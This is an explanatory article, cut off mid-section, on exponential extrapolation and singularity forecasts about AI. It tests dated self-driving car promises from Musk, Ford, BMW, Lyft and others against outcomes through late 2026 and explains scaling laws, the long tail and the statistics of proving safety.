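# Exponential extrapolation and singularity hype in public claims about AI

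## What do "exponential" and "singularity" mean in claims about AI?

Exponential extrapolation is a forecasting method that assumes a quantity that has grown by a steady percentage will keep growing by that percentage, and calculates when it will reach a given level. Demographers, epidemiologists and chip makers use it. In public discussion of artificial intelligence (AI), people have used it to predict when we will have driverless cars, machines as capable as people, and the "singularity", a supposed point after which technological progress is too fast for anyone to foresee what follows. Some of these forecasts rest on decades of measurement, while others are hype, meaning public claims made with more confidence than the evidence offered for them supports. Part of the problem is that "exponential" means little more than "fast" in everyday speech.

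### Four curves

In mathematics, a quantity grows exponentially when it grows by a constant factor in each equal period, so its doubling time (the time it takes to double) stays the same. Exponential growth can be slow. A savings account at 2% annual interest grows exponentially, with a doubling time of about 35 years. The formula is y = a × 2^(t/d), where a is the starting value, t the time elapsed and d the doubling time.

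Linear growth (y = a + bt) adds a constant amount in each period. In a power law (y = a × x^k), multiplying the input x by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by another fixed factor. If k is 2, doubling the input quadruples the output. The input can be time, but in AI it is more often data or computing power. The "scaling laws" that link a model's error to what went into its training are power laws.

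A logistic curve, also called an S-curve or sigmoid, has a ceiling K and follows the equation y = K / (1 + c × 2^(−t/d)), where the constant c sets how far below the ceiling the curve starts. It grows almost exponentially at first and later flattens. Its inflection point, where growth per period stops rising and begins to fall, is at half the ceiling.

| Curve | Formula | t = 2 | t = 4 | t = 6 | t = 8 | t = 10 | t = 12 |
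|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 + 1.5t | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Power law | t^2 | 4 | 16 | 36 | 64 | 100 | 144 |
| Exponential | 2^t | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 2^(−t)) | 4 | 16 | 60 | 204 | 506 | 804 |

All four curves equal 4 in period 2, and three of them are still equal in period 4 when rounded to the nearest whole number. By period 12, the exponential is five times as high as the logistic curve and more than 200 times as high as the straight line.

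On an ordinary axis, where equal distances stand for equal amounts, linear growth is a straight line and logistic growth is an S. The exponential and this power law both curve upward and are hard to tell apart by eye. A logarithmic axis separates them because equal distances stand for equal factors, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth becomes a straight line whose slope gives the doubling time, while linear growth and the power law become curves that get less steep as they rise. The power law becomes straight only if the horizontal axis is logarithmic too. The logistic curve climbs in a straight line and then levels off, but the start of the bend is easy to miss. In period 10 the logistic curve is already at half the exponential's value, yet on a logarithmic chart running from 1 to 4,096 that gap takes up one twelfth of the height.

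An exponential curve has no "knee", despite the popular phrase, but the choice of axis can make it appear to have one. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the American inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote that technology was beginning to reach the "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable and soon afterwards explosive. When the curve in the table is plotted on a linear axis up to period 8, it seems to turn upward at about period 6. Extending the plot to period 12 moves the apparent turn to about period 10. On a logarithmic axis, the curve is a straight line.

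Kurzweil's parable of the lily pads is a better guide. The pads double every few days. While they cover less than 1% of the lake, its owner sees no danger and goes on holiday, and seven doublings later they cover all of it. Kurzweil used this to illustrate the nature of exponential growth, and it does show how late such growth becomes visible. It also shows a limit he didn't mean to illustrate, since the pads can't double again once they fill the lake.

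### Growth of what?

A claim about exponential growth in AI may refer to an input (data, computing, money), a test score, or a practical effect such as work done or accidents avoided. A finding about one of these does not carry over to the others.

If every tenfold increase in computing adds five points to a model's test score, and computing grows tenfold every two years, then computing grows exponentially while the score rises linearly, by two and a half points a year. A percentage score also cannot keep doubling, because it stops at 100. The practical effect of a gain can be larger or smaller than the score suggests. A system that improves from 99% to 99.99% correct gains less than one point but makes a hundredth as many errors, which may decide whether a car or medical device is safe enough to use.

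People also read too much into a single good performance. In an essay on mistaken predictions about AI, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017) pointed out that if a stranger tells us a photograph shows people playing Frisbee, we rightly assume the stranger also knows what shape a Frisbee is and whether people can eat one. The image-labelling programs of the time could produce the caption but could not answer either question. Today's AI models answer both easily, but Brooks's warning still applies, because a system that does one task well may lack the general competence of a person who does that task well.

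Capability, which is what a system can do when tested, also differs from deployment, which is how widely people use it. Brooks recalled that in 1987 Ernst Dickmanns and his team in Munich had an autonomous van drive 20 kilometres on a public motorway at 90 kilometres an hour. Thirty years later, Brooks still counted no deployment of self-driving cars. He attributed this partly to economics. Many cars sold in 2017 will still be on the road in 2040, whereas Facebook can release new features almost hourly because another copy of a program costs next to nothing. By the same reasoning, a chatbot can spread much faster than a robot. His case for slow deployment is therefore strong for cars and factories but weaker for software.

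For cars, it also matters who is responsible for the driving. In a supervised car, the system steers and brakes, but a human driver must watch and take over when needed. In a driverless car, nobody on board is responsible for driving. The usual scale comes from SAE International, an engineering society. At levels 0 to 2, a human drives or supervises throughout. At level 3, the human may look away but must take over on request. At level 4, the car needs no human fallback within set conditions, such as one city in fair weather, and at level 5 it needs none wherever a person could drive. Steady improvement at level 2 is weak evidence about level 4, because the attentive driver catches faults that would otherwise cause a crash.

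### Three ideas of a singularity

The British statistician I. J. Good argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that machines might improve themselves without limit. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

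This reasoning requires each round of design to make the next one faster, or at least no slower, which Good took for granted. It doesn't depend on a growth curve. He separately judged it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, used the word "singularity" for the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. He traced the word to John von Neumann, who had spoken in the 1950s of accelerating progress in general. For Vinge the singularity was a limit on foresight, a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, based largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He gave specific years because a fellow writer, Charles Platt, had remarked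 that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years.

Vinge also described how he might be wrong. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the hardware of the day could fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. In that case, hardware trends might level off in the early 2000s because engineers would be unable to automate increasingly complex chip design, and no runaway would follow. Few forecasters in this field have been as open about what would count against their predictions. About four years remain in the window Vinge gave.

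Kurzweil's 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* argues that technology speeds up because each generation of tools helps to make the next. He accepted that exponential growth in any single technology runs into a limit. He thought Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, was an S-curve that would end by 2019. But he held that a new technology takes over whenever an old one flattens, as had already happened at least four times in computing, and that the successive S-curves add up to continuing exponential growth. He and his critics disagree mainly about this claim, because past replacements show that a new technology can arrive in time but don't guarantee that the next one will.

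From 49 calculating machines, Kurzweil found that computing speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Because the doubling time kept shrinking, this growth was faster than exponential, and he called it "double" exponential. The main dates he drew from this trend in 2001 were for hardware. He put the brain at 20 million billion calculations per second and expected $1,000 to buy that much around 2023, and to buy the equivalent of all human brains around 2049.

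Kurzweil gave his better-known dates in the questions and answers that accompany his 2005 book, where he expected the hardware and software for human-level AI by the end of the 2020s and set the Singularity at 2045. The publisher's summary of his 2024 sequel gives the same dates. He uses "Singularity" to mean a rate of change too fast for unaided people to follow, the "nearly vertical" part of the curve, but he concedes that growth rates stay finite. How steep the curve looks therefore depends on the scale of the graph, as does the position of its knee. A quantity could become infinite at a finite date only if its growth fed on itself more strongly than exponential growth does.

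### The form of the argument

Most AI predictions that give a date have four parts: a period of measured data, an assumed curve, a threshold and a date. One example is Kurzweil's prediction that the Singularity will come in 2045, whose reasoning the research project AI Impacts reconstructed in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015). Kurzweil projected that in the early 2030s $1,000 would buy 10^17 calculations per second. The world would by then be spending at least a trillion dollars a year on computing, enough to buy a billion times as much, or 10^26 calculations per second, which is about the capacity of all living human brains. He identified the Singularity with the point in the mid-2040s when $1,000 alone would buy 10^26 calculations per second, so that a year's new hardware would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

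The data behind an extrapolation can cover too short a period, leave out cases that don't fit the trend, or measure the wrong thing. Kurzweil's data cover a century, far longer than most, but they track the price of computing, which is an input, while his conclusion is about intelligence.

Brooks listed three reasons an exponential extrapolation can fail: the process meets a physical limit, customers stop wanting more, or the growth was never exponential. His example of lost demand is the iPod. For about $400, a buyer got 10 gigabytes of storage in 2003 and 160 in 2007, a doubling every year. Ten more years of doubling would have given some 160,000 gigabytes, but the top iPod of 2017 had 128, because the 2007 model could already hold any reasonable person's music collection. Growth can also continue for decades after a sceptic might expect it to flatten. In 1965 Gordon Moore extrapolated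 just ten years ahead from only four data points, and his trend continued for fifty years, though its doubling time lengthened from one year to more than two.

Kurzweil's date depends mostly on his assumption that the doubling time keeps shrinking. Going from 10^17 to 10^26 takes about thirty doublings, and he fits them into roughly fourteen years, so the doubling time has to fall to about half a year. If computing per dollar kept doubling once a year, the rate he reported in 2001, it would reach the same threshold in the early 2060s.

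A threshold is a poor marker of an event if crossing it would not bring the event about. AI Impacts saw no clear reason to place the Singularity at the point where machines reach a billion times human capacity rather than where they match it, more than ten years earlier. Sceptics also choose doubtful thresholds. In 2017, Brooks argued that self-improving AI was remote because no program understood a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. AI models now write and correct long programs, but people still dispute whether they can improve themselves without human help.

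A predicted date can be wrong even when the other parts of the claim hold, because it also depends on things the chart doesn't measure. Kurzweil called brain-scale hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level intelligence and expected reverse engineering of the brain to supply the software. AI Impacts noted that he never gave the software a timetable that could be compared with the one for hardware. A chart may show self-driving cars making fewer errors per kilometre, but the date when people can ride without a driver also depends on regulators, factories and the price of the car.

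## What was promised about self-driving cars, and what arrived?

Predictions about self-driving cars are among the easiest AI predictions to check, because many came with a year attached, most of those years have passed, and anyone can see whether a car has someone at the wheel. In the latest, on 3 December 2026, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told shareholders near Austin, Texas, that he was 99% confident the company's unsupervised driving software would work "everywhere on Earth next year", according to Ehsan (2026), in *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*. The German news agency dpa (2026) reported that he also said availability would depend on regulators, so his date applied only to what the software could do.

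### The promises

Most of the people who made the earlier promises ran companies, and one ran a government department. They gave their dates in their own announcements, interviews and talks.

| Speaker | Date and occasion | Claim | Deadline | Outcome at the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlos Ghosn, Nissan | August 2013, company announcement | Nissan will have commercially viable autonomous driving in several models | 2020 | No. Its cars needed a supervising driver |
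| Elon Musk, Tesla | Autumn 2014, interview | A person will be able to sleep in the car and wake up at the destination; regulators will need two or three more years | 2019–2020 for the technology | No |
| Chris Urmson, Google | March 2015, TED talk | His team is committed to making sure that his 11-year-old son never needs a driving licence | Late 2019 | No. The first driverless service open to the public began near Phoenix in 2020 |
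| Elon Musk | December 2015, interview with *Fortune* | Tesla will have complete autonomy in about two years | End of 2017 | No |
| BMW, with Intel and Mobileye | July 2016, joint announcement | Highly and fully automated driving will be in series production | 2021 | No. The new model needed a supervising driver |
| Ford | August 2016, company announcement | A high-volume car without steering wheel or pedals will work in a ride-hailing service | 2021 | No. Ford's partner Argo AI closed in 2022 |
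| Anthony Foxx, US transportation secretary | 2016, interview | Families across the country will be able to call an autonomous vehicle to take them to work or school | 2021 | No, except around Phoenix |
| John Zimmer, Lyft | September 2016, essay | Autonomous cars will provide most Lyft rides; private car ownership will all but end in major US cities | 2021 for the rides, 2025 for ownership | No to both |
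| Elon Musk | October 2016, press call | A Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York without anyone touching the controls | End of 2017 | No. Tesla made no such drive |
| Elon Musk | April 2019, investor event | More than a million Tesla robotaxis will be on the road | 2020 | No. There were none |
| Elon Musk | July 2025, earnings call | Tesla will probably offer autonomous rides to half the US population, if regulators approve | End of 2025 | No. It served two areas, with an employee in the car |
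| Elon Musk | 3 December 2026, shareholders' meeting | Unsupervised driving will work everywhere on Earth; availability depends on regulators | End of 2027 | Open |

Some of these promises were much harder to keep than others. Ford meant a taxi that would work within a mapped area, which is level 4 on the SAE scale. Musk described a car that could take a sleeping passenger from any home to any destination, which is close to level 5. For Zimmer's claim to come true, self-driving cars had to work and millions of people had to be willing to sell their own cars.

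In 2014, Musk thought self-driving technology was five or six years away. He said two years in 2015, a little over one in 2016, and about five months in July 2025. The target moved from 2017 to 2027, but he never again allowed as much time as he had in 2014. Someone who treated each missed date as evidence of how hard the problem was would have lengthened the estimate at least once.

The proviso about regulators is also old, since Musk attached some version of it in 2014, 2019 and 2025. Regulators do hold companies back, but they weren't the reason Tesla fell short in Austin, its home city. Texas has let companies run cars without a driver since 2017, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was carrying passengers in Austin without drivers when Tesla started its service there in June 2025. Tesla kept an employee in each car until January 2026.

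The proviso makes it hard to show that the 2027 promise has failed. If a country has not approved the software, nobody can show whether it drives there safely without supervision. As Ehsan noted, every country sets its own rules, and courts and insurers still have to decide who pays when a car with no driver crashes. Nine European Union countries had approved Tesla's software by the third quarter of 2026, all on condition that a driver supervises it. A fairer test at the end of 2027 would be whether Tesla runs unsupervised cars throughout the places that already allow them.

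### A sceptic, a gambler and a retraction

On 1 January 2018, before most of the deadlines in the table had passed, Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions and promised to review it every year until 2050. Most of his driving predictions give the earliest year he thought something could happen. He expected no driverless taxi service in a major US city before 2022, even one limited to fixed pick-up points, and none before 2032 that would pick people up and drop them off anywhere. He thought the first motorway lane reserved for driverless cars would open no earlier than 2021, and that any American with enough money would be able to buy a flying car no earlier than 2036.

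In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, his eighth review, Brooks (2026) concluded that his predictions, which also cover robots and space travel, had held up well and had if anything been a little too optimistic. That record is somewhat less impressive because a prediction that something will come "no earlier than" a given year can fail only if it comes early. The reserved lane, for example, still does not exist, and Brooks will be right whether it opens in 2030 or never. But he made his predictions when Ford, BMW and Tesla were all promising the opposite, and any of them could have proved him wrong within four years.

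Waymo is difficult to score against Brooks's list of predictions. It opened its San Francisco service to everyone in 2024, and passengers there can order a car through an app, much as they would an Uber. This appears to be the service Brooks had ruled out before 2032, but he counts his prediction as neither right nor wrong. In 2025 he introduced the label "hemming and hawing" for promised technologies that seem to have arrived but depend on people whose role the companies never disclose. His definition of a self-driving car had always excluded cars that receive control inputs from a remote driver.

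During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped at dark traffic lights and blocked busy junctions. The company explained three days later that its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes sends a request for a person to confirm the choice. The cars had got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Brooks inferred that Waymo had too few people on duty for a fleet he put at perhaps a thousand vehicles. He also described an app called Honk, through which Waymo pays gig workers around $20 for tasks such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

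This remote help does not disqualify Waymo under the SAE definitions, which separate remote assistance, where a person advises the car, from remote driving, where a person steers it. A Waymo that sends a request for confirmation still does its own steering and braking. The backlog is also evidence against a hidden driver for every car, since requests form a queue only when a few people serve many vehicles. Brooks's stronger point is about profitability, which he expects the rate of human intervention to decide. A passenger can't see that rate. But his 2018 prediction was about a service, and by any ordinary reading that service arrived about eight years before the earliest date he allowed.

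In early 2016, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano bet at even odds that people would be able to hail a self-driving car in ten US cities by July 2023. Nearly everyone he spoke to disagreed, so he ended up making about a dozen such bets. Christiano (2023) announced that he had lost them all. Only Waymo's Phoenix service, which he dated to 2022, came close to counting.

He had put the probability at 60% in April 2016 and below 50% by 2018. Looking back, he thought 30–40% would have been right for someone who had spent only 10 to 20 hours on the subject. He also thought 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%, because by 2023 the technology and the rules were far enough along that the exact date depended on chance events such as the pandemic. When asked for a new forecast, he gave a median of two and a half years, or about the start of 2026, for ten of the fifty largest US cities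 to have a service. Waymo's list of cities had passed that mark by 1 September 2026, so his second estimate was off by months.

Christiano disputes the common claim that experts in general were too optimistic. The people he talked to in technology and academia mostly thought 50% was too high, and the three who worked on self-driving cars called it crazy. He attributes the impression of wild optimism to company valuations, vague headlines and "Elon Musk saying things". His account is a useful correction, but a small group of acquaintances is weak evidence about a whole industry. It also fits poorly with the announcements from Ford and BMW, which gave target years for their planned products.

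The Australian economist John Quiggin had no money at stake, but he examined his own error more closely than most. In *Getting it wrong on self-driving vehicles* (December 2021), he called a couple of his earlier, enthusiastic blog posts on the subject "massively premature". He had argued for years that information technology was advancing rapidly while transport stood still. When early self-driving vehicles completed trials in the desert, he decided that advances in computing had finally reached transport, but the trials had solved only the easiest part of the problem. He also admitted to wishful thinking, because he disliked driving and was approaching the age at which many people have to give it up. He added that he tended to defend positions once he had taken them in public.

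Some of his readers were too pessimistic. One, David J. Littleboy, commented that driverless cars would continue not to happen because the AI of the day was "a crock". The Phoenix service that nearly qualified for Christiano's bets came the following year.

### Where things stand in late 2026

Waymo leads in the United States by a wide margin. In November the Los Angeles Times (2026), in *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County*, counted 15 US cities with its service. The company does not publish exact fleet figures. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, reproduced a Bloomberg breakdown that gave San Francisco more than 1,200 cars, Los Angeles more than 900 and Phoenix more than 500, with only dozens each in newer markets such as Denver and Tampa. He put the total at at least 3,800 on 1 September. By 20 October it was roughly 4,000, according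 to Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. The plan for 20,000 cars comes from unnamed sources who spoke to the news site Semafor, and is still only a promise.

California's figures are more reliable because the state's Public Utilities Commission collects and publishes them. They show 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in September 2026, the most in any month so far, according to Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. The cars carried no passengers for nearly half the miles they drove. dpa put the national total at more than 500,000 rides a week.

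Waymo's published safety record is good. Its own researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same areas, and found 85% fewer crashes that caused a suspected serious injury. Outsiders can examine the crash reports that the company must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The Los Angeles Times found from those reports that Waymo crashes in Los Angeles County tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew. About 80% of Waymo's crashes there in 2026 caused no apparent injury, and fewer than 1% caused a suspected serious one. Waymo has reported fewer crashes per million miles every year since 2023.

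A low average can hide problems in particular settings. In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, according to the Bulgarian newspaper Сега (2026) in *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти*. On 5 November three Waymo cars had driven into an active construction zone, and a day later another tried to get round police vehicles deliberately slowing traffic. The department cited similar incidents in May and called the cars an immediate threat to public safety on freeways. Waymo then suspended freeway rides for customers in every market that had them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. City rides continued, as did testing on those freeways with trained staff at the wheel.

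Tesla is smaller and growing fast from a low base. By the end of November it ran cars without a supervisor in five cities in Texas and three in Florida, but it still used a safety supervisor in the San Francisco Bay Area. The best public count comes from a Texas register of vehicles that each operator may run without a driver. Tesla had 42 vehicles on it in late May, according to Teslarati's *Tesla overtakes Waymo in Texas as Robotaxi fleet performs shock flip* (2026). On 25 November, Tesla Mag's *822 Cybercab contre 734 Model Y* (2026) counted 1,556, of which 822 were Cybercabs, two-seat cars with no steering wheel or pedals. Hale's *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (2026) reported 1,107 Cybercabs a day later, which would bring Tesla's Texas total to about 1,840. Waymo had 1,321 vehicles on the same register in mid-November, according to Teslarati's *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just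 had its biggest day ever* (2026).

Registration only permits a car to operate, so many of the cars may be parked. Riders had logged only 518 of the 1,107 Cybercabs. The legality of Cybercabs is also disputed. US rules require a brake pedal, though a manufacturer can get an exemption for up to 2,500 vehicles. Tesla did not apply for one. It instead certified for itself that the cars comply, dpa reported.

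Tesla reports its own safety figures. The Chinese outlet 财闻 (2026), in *特斯拉股东大会*, put the service's total at 10 million driverless miles by December 2026 and reported no injuries, airbag deployments or collisions with pedestrians or cyclists between 22 January and 18 October. The total in October was only about 3.3 million miles, so that record covers about a third of the 10 million.

In January 2026 Brooks wrote that Tesla had only "a facade of being operational" and was not on a path to a real service. Tesla has since removed the employees from its cars in eight cities, so his judgment already looks too harsh, though Waymo remains far ahead. He may still be right that the survival of driverless taxis in the United States depends on Waymo and Amazon's Zoox, which he ranks a distant second.

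Cruise, which General Motors owned, once led the field. Brooks credits it with the first regular driverless service in the centre of a major US city, San Francisco. For about a year, anyone extrapolating from its list of cities would have wrongly predicted that it would stay in the lead. In October 2023 a conventional car hit a pedestrian, and a Cruise car then dragged her along the street. Cruise was not open about what had happened. General Motors suspended operations that autumn and shut the company down in December 2024.

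### How late were the promises?

Predictions of driverless taxis in big cities were a few years early. Urmson's was off by about a year for a Phoenix suburb and by five years for the area near Google's offices. Christiano's prediction of ten cities came true about three years late. What Foxx described for 2021 is now available in about fifteen cities, but far from nationwide. The cars without steering wheels or pedals that Ford promised are also on the road about five years late, built by Tesla and Zoox instead.

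Cars that people can buy are further behind. Nissan had promised them by 2020 and BMW by 2021. Tesla began inviting selected customers to buy a Cybercab in November 2026, and MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage* (2026) reports that Tesla expected to sell a few in December. The car has no controls and works only inside mapped areas, so an owner can't take it anywhere else. At the end of 2025, eight years after the deadline for the coast-to-coast drive, a Tesla owner reported crossing the country without having to take over, though he sat behind the wheel and supervised.

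None of the promises in the table is ten years overdue yet, but the first soon will be. Musk said in December 2015 that complete autonomy was about two years away. If his newest prediction comes true on its last possible day, he will have been wrong by a decade. Lyft will probably do worse. Its finance chief, Michael Brous, said in November 2026 that robotaxis would take "a long time" to reach a meaningful scale (Sriram, 2026, *Lyft to expand Waymo robotaxi fleet in Nashville by year-end*). Lyft's promise that most of its rides would be autonomous by 2021 will also be ten years late if it is still unmet in 2031. Private car ownership in large American cities shows no sign of ending.

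Tesla is also far from meeting its promise to reach half the US population. Even if it served everyone in the metropolitan areas around the eight cities where it runs driverless cars, it would reach about a tenth of the population.

The million robotaxis are numerically the largest miss. Musk reasoned in 2019 that Tesla had already sold, or would soon sell, the cars, and that a software update would turn them into taxis. Tesla now has 1.7 million paying customers for its driving software, according to MarketBeat, but they have to supervise it. At the December meeting, Musk agreed that an owner with the computer Tesla introduced in 2019 could transfer the software to a newer car at a discount, which suggests that an update may not be enough for the older car.

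If only cars with permission to drive themselves count, Texas has about 1,840, and that number would have to double about nine times to reach a million. It doubled roughly every five weeks between late May and late November, and at that pace it would reach a million in the autumn of 2027. If it doubled once a year instead, it would reach a million around the start of 2036, fifteen years late. The registrations cover only six months and arrive in batches of up to 285 a day, so they aren't enough to tell which date is closer.

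## Why did more data and more miles not bring driverless cars on schedule?

Doubling the distance a company's cars drive between mistakes is harder than doubling its fleet. Many developers expected more data to make mistakes rarer, because a fleet that covers more miles encounters more situations from which its software can learn. In an interview that CleanTechnica (2019) summarised, Musk said more than 400,000 Teslas were supplying data from radar, eight cameras and twelve ultrasonic sensors. "All input is error," he said, meaning that whenever a driver had to take over from Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, the company studied what to improve. More data does improve driving software, but each further improvement takes far more data than the last.

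### How error falls as data grows

The relation between data and error usually follows a scaling law:

E = a × N^(−b) + c

Here E is the error rate, N is the amount of data, a sets the level from which error starts, and the exponent b determines how quickly error falls as N grows. The constant c is a floor, the error that remains however much data the developer adds. No settled theory supplies the values of a, b and c, so researchers estimate them by training many models and fitting a curve to the results. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trace the idea to 2017, when Joel Hestness and colleagues found power laws in translation, language modelling, image processing and speech recognition. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found one for language models that held across a ten-million-fold range.

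If we ignore the error floor, cutting error to a tenth takes 10^(1/b) times as much data, where b is the exponent in the power law relating error to data. That is 100 times as much if b is 0.5 and 10,000 times as much if b is 0.25. In the second case, a developer with a million miles of data would need ten billion miles to make a tenth as many mistakes per mile.

The formula relates error to the amount of data, not to time, so error falls exponentially over time only while data grows exponentially. If data grows by a factor of g each year, error shrinks by a factor of g^b each year. A fleet of fixed size adds the same number of miles every year, so its data grows only linearly, and each tenfold reduction in error takes much longer than the one before.

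Suppose b is 0.5 and a car that fails once every 100 miles needs to reach 500,000 miles between failures. That target is somewhat more than the 400,000 miles that the podcaster Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, gave as a human driver's average between mistakes. If the developer's data grows 100-fold a year, failures become ten times rarer each year, and the required 5,000-fold improvement takes 3.7 years. If data only doubles each year, the distance between failures grows by 41% a year and the same improvement takes about 25 years. The table shows miles between failures in both cases, and in a third where the data grows fast but the error has a floor.

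| Years from now | Data grows 100-fold a year | Data doubles each year | Data grows 100-fold a year, but one failure per 10,000 miles is the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 141 | 917 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 200 | 5,025 |
| 3 | 100,000 | 283 | 9,099 |
| 4 | 1,000,000 | 400 | 9,902 |

After one year, the floor changes the result by less than a tenth, which a forecaster could easily dismiss as noise. By the fourth year, it makes the car a hundred times worse than forecast.

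A company can easily grow its data 100-fold in a year by going from two test cars to two hundred, but no company can keep up that rate. A 5,000-fold improvement needs 25 million times as much data. A company that began with 10,000 miles would need 250 billion, about a twelfth of what all Americans drive in a year. If its data grew 100-fold a year for two years and then doubled each year, the car would reach 10,000 miles between failures on schedule, but it would need another eleven years to complete the 5,000-fold improvement.

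### The long tail and the march of nines

More driving data improves driverless cars slowly because so much of it is repetitive. Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo note that uneventful behaviour, such as driving straight, dominates their data. Safety depends largely on the long tail of situations that are each rare but together common enough to matter.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 10,000 kinds of odd situation and each occurs once in a million miles, so a car meets one every 100 miles on average. Suppose also, generously, that the software masters a situation after meeting it once. After five million miles, the fleet has met more than 99% of them. But there may be another million kinds that each occur once in 100 million miles. Together these are just as common as the first group, yet in five million miles the fleet has met only about 5% of them. It would have to drive 500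 million miles to cover them as thoroughly. Real software can also apply what it learned in one situation to a similar one, so rare situations are less of an obstacle than this example suggests. A large part of the disagreement about recent models is over how well they do this.

The construction zone and the slow-moving police vehicles that led California to bar Waymo from its freeways in November 2026 are typical of the long tail of rare driving situations. A citywide power cut is even harder to handle because it affects every car in the city at once.

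Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, calls the effort to deal with such cases a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, and one that works 99% of the time has two. He told Patel in October 2025 that every nine takes the same amount of work, and that his team at Tesla got through two or three in five years.

Taken literally, this rule implies faster progress than the scaling law. If every nine takes the same work, a team of constant size makes errors ten times rarer at regular intervals, which is exponential improvement. Under a scaling law with b = 0.5, each nine takes 100 times as much data as the one before. Both can be true only if the team's data and tools improve fast enough to offset the growing data requirement. At two or three nines in five years, the 5,000-fold improvement in the example would take between six and nine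 years, so even exponential progress can disappoint a forecaster who expects each nine to take a few months.

Demonstrations make this mistake easy, because a car that fails once every 100 miles will complete nine out of ten 10-mile demonstrations without a fault. Around 2014, a friend at Google's car project, now Waymo, took Karpathy for a drive around Palo Alto. The car drove perfectly, and Karpathy thought the technology was very close. The first driverless service open to the public came about six years later.

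*The Wrinkle In Forecasting Autonomous Cars*, an essay from the investor Slow Ventures, had raised the same problem in 2017. It compared a hypothetical college team that could reach 90% reliability on a small budget with a well-funded professional team that could reach 99.9%. The question was how much each further nine would cost. Amazon and Facebook could earn money from each stage of an unfinished technology and move on to another when progress slowed. A car that drives itself 99% of the time may be a useful safety aid, but it still needs a driver, so the essay argued that autonomy earns no "partial credit". That claim was too strong, since Tesla has sold supervised software to 1.7 million customers, but it holds for taxis, where a company hopes to save the driver's wage.

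### Why safety is slow to prove

Even when a car is safe enough, its developer can't prove it quickly, because the worst accidents are rare among human drivers too. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, worked out how far a fleet would have to drive to demonstrate its reliability.

The best-known figure in their report comes from a short calculation, whose inputs appear in *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so let F = 0.0000000109 be the chance of a death in any one mile. If a driverless car were exactly as dangerous, its chance of covering n miles without a death would be (1 − F)^n. To be 95% confident that the car is no more dangerous than that, the developer has to drive far enough for this chance to fall to 5%:

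(1 − F)^n = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover the required 275 million miles, and they would have to do it without a death. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. In 2016 the most experienced developer had logged about 1.3 million. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide the evidence before the cars went on sale, and that some comparisons would take hundreds of billions of miles.

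Less severe accidents are more common, so they provide evidence after fewer miles. Americans suffered about 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so the same formula requires only about four million injury-free miles. This is why Waymo's researchers could find a large reduction in serious injuries after 56.7 million miles. Human drivers would have caused about 0.6 deaths over that distance, so a record with no deaths would have provided almost no evidence of safety.

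Safety engineers have criticised the RAND calculation. On a specialist mailing list, Ladkin (2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*) complained that Kalra and Paddock had cited neither Butler and Finelli nor Littlewood and Strigini, who had worked on the same problem in aerospace more than two decades earlier. In the same discussion, Phil Koopman called the paper dated and said that researchers had since explored the limits of such calculations. One limit is that the formula assumes the same chance of failure on every mile, but a software update changes how the car drives, and miles in sunny Phoenix are poor evidence of how it will perform in snow. A developer that updates its software every month would need an enormous fleet to accumulate 275 million miles on one version.

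The time needed to prove safety did not stop companies from launching. Waymo, for example, opened its Phoenix service long before it had driven 275 million miles without a driver. The calculation explains why a careful company would begin with a few cars in an easy place and expand gradually, but not why most of the promised cars did not exist on their due dates.

### What disengagement reports show

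California's Department of Motor Vehicles has required companies that test self-driving cars with a safety driver to report each year how many miles they drove and how often a human took over from the system, which is called a disengagement. Journalists ranked the companies by the ratio of these two numbers, which changed much faster than death rates.

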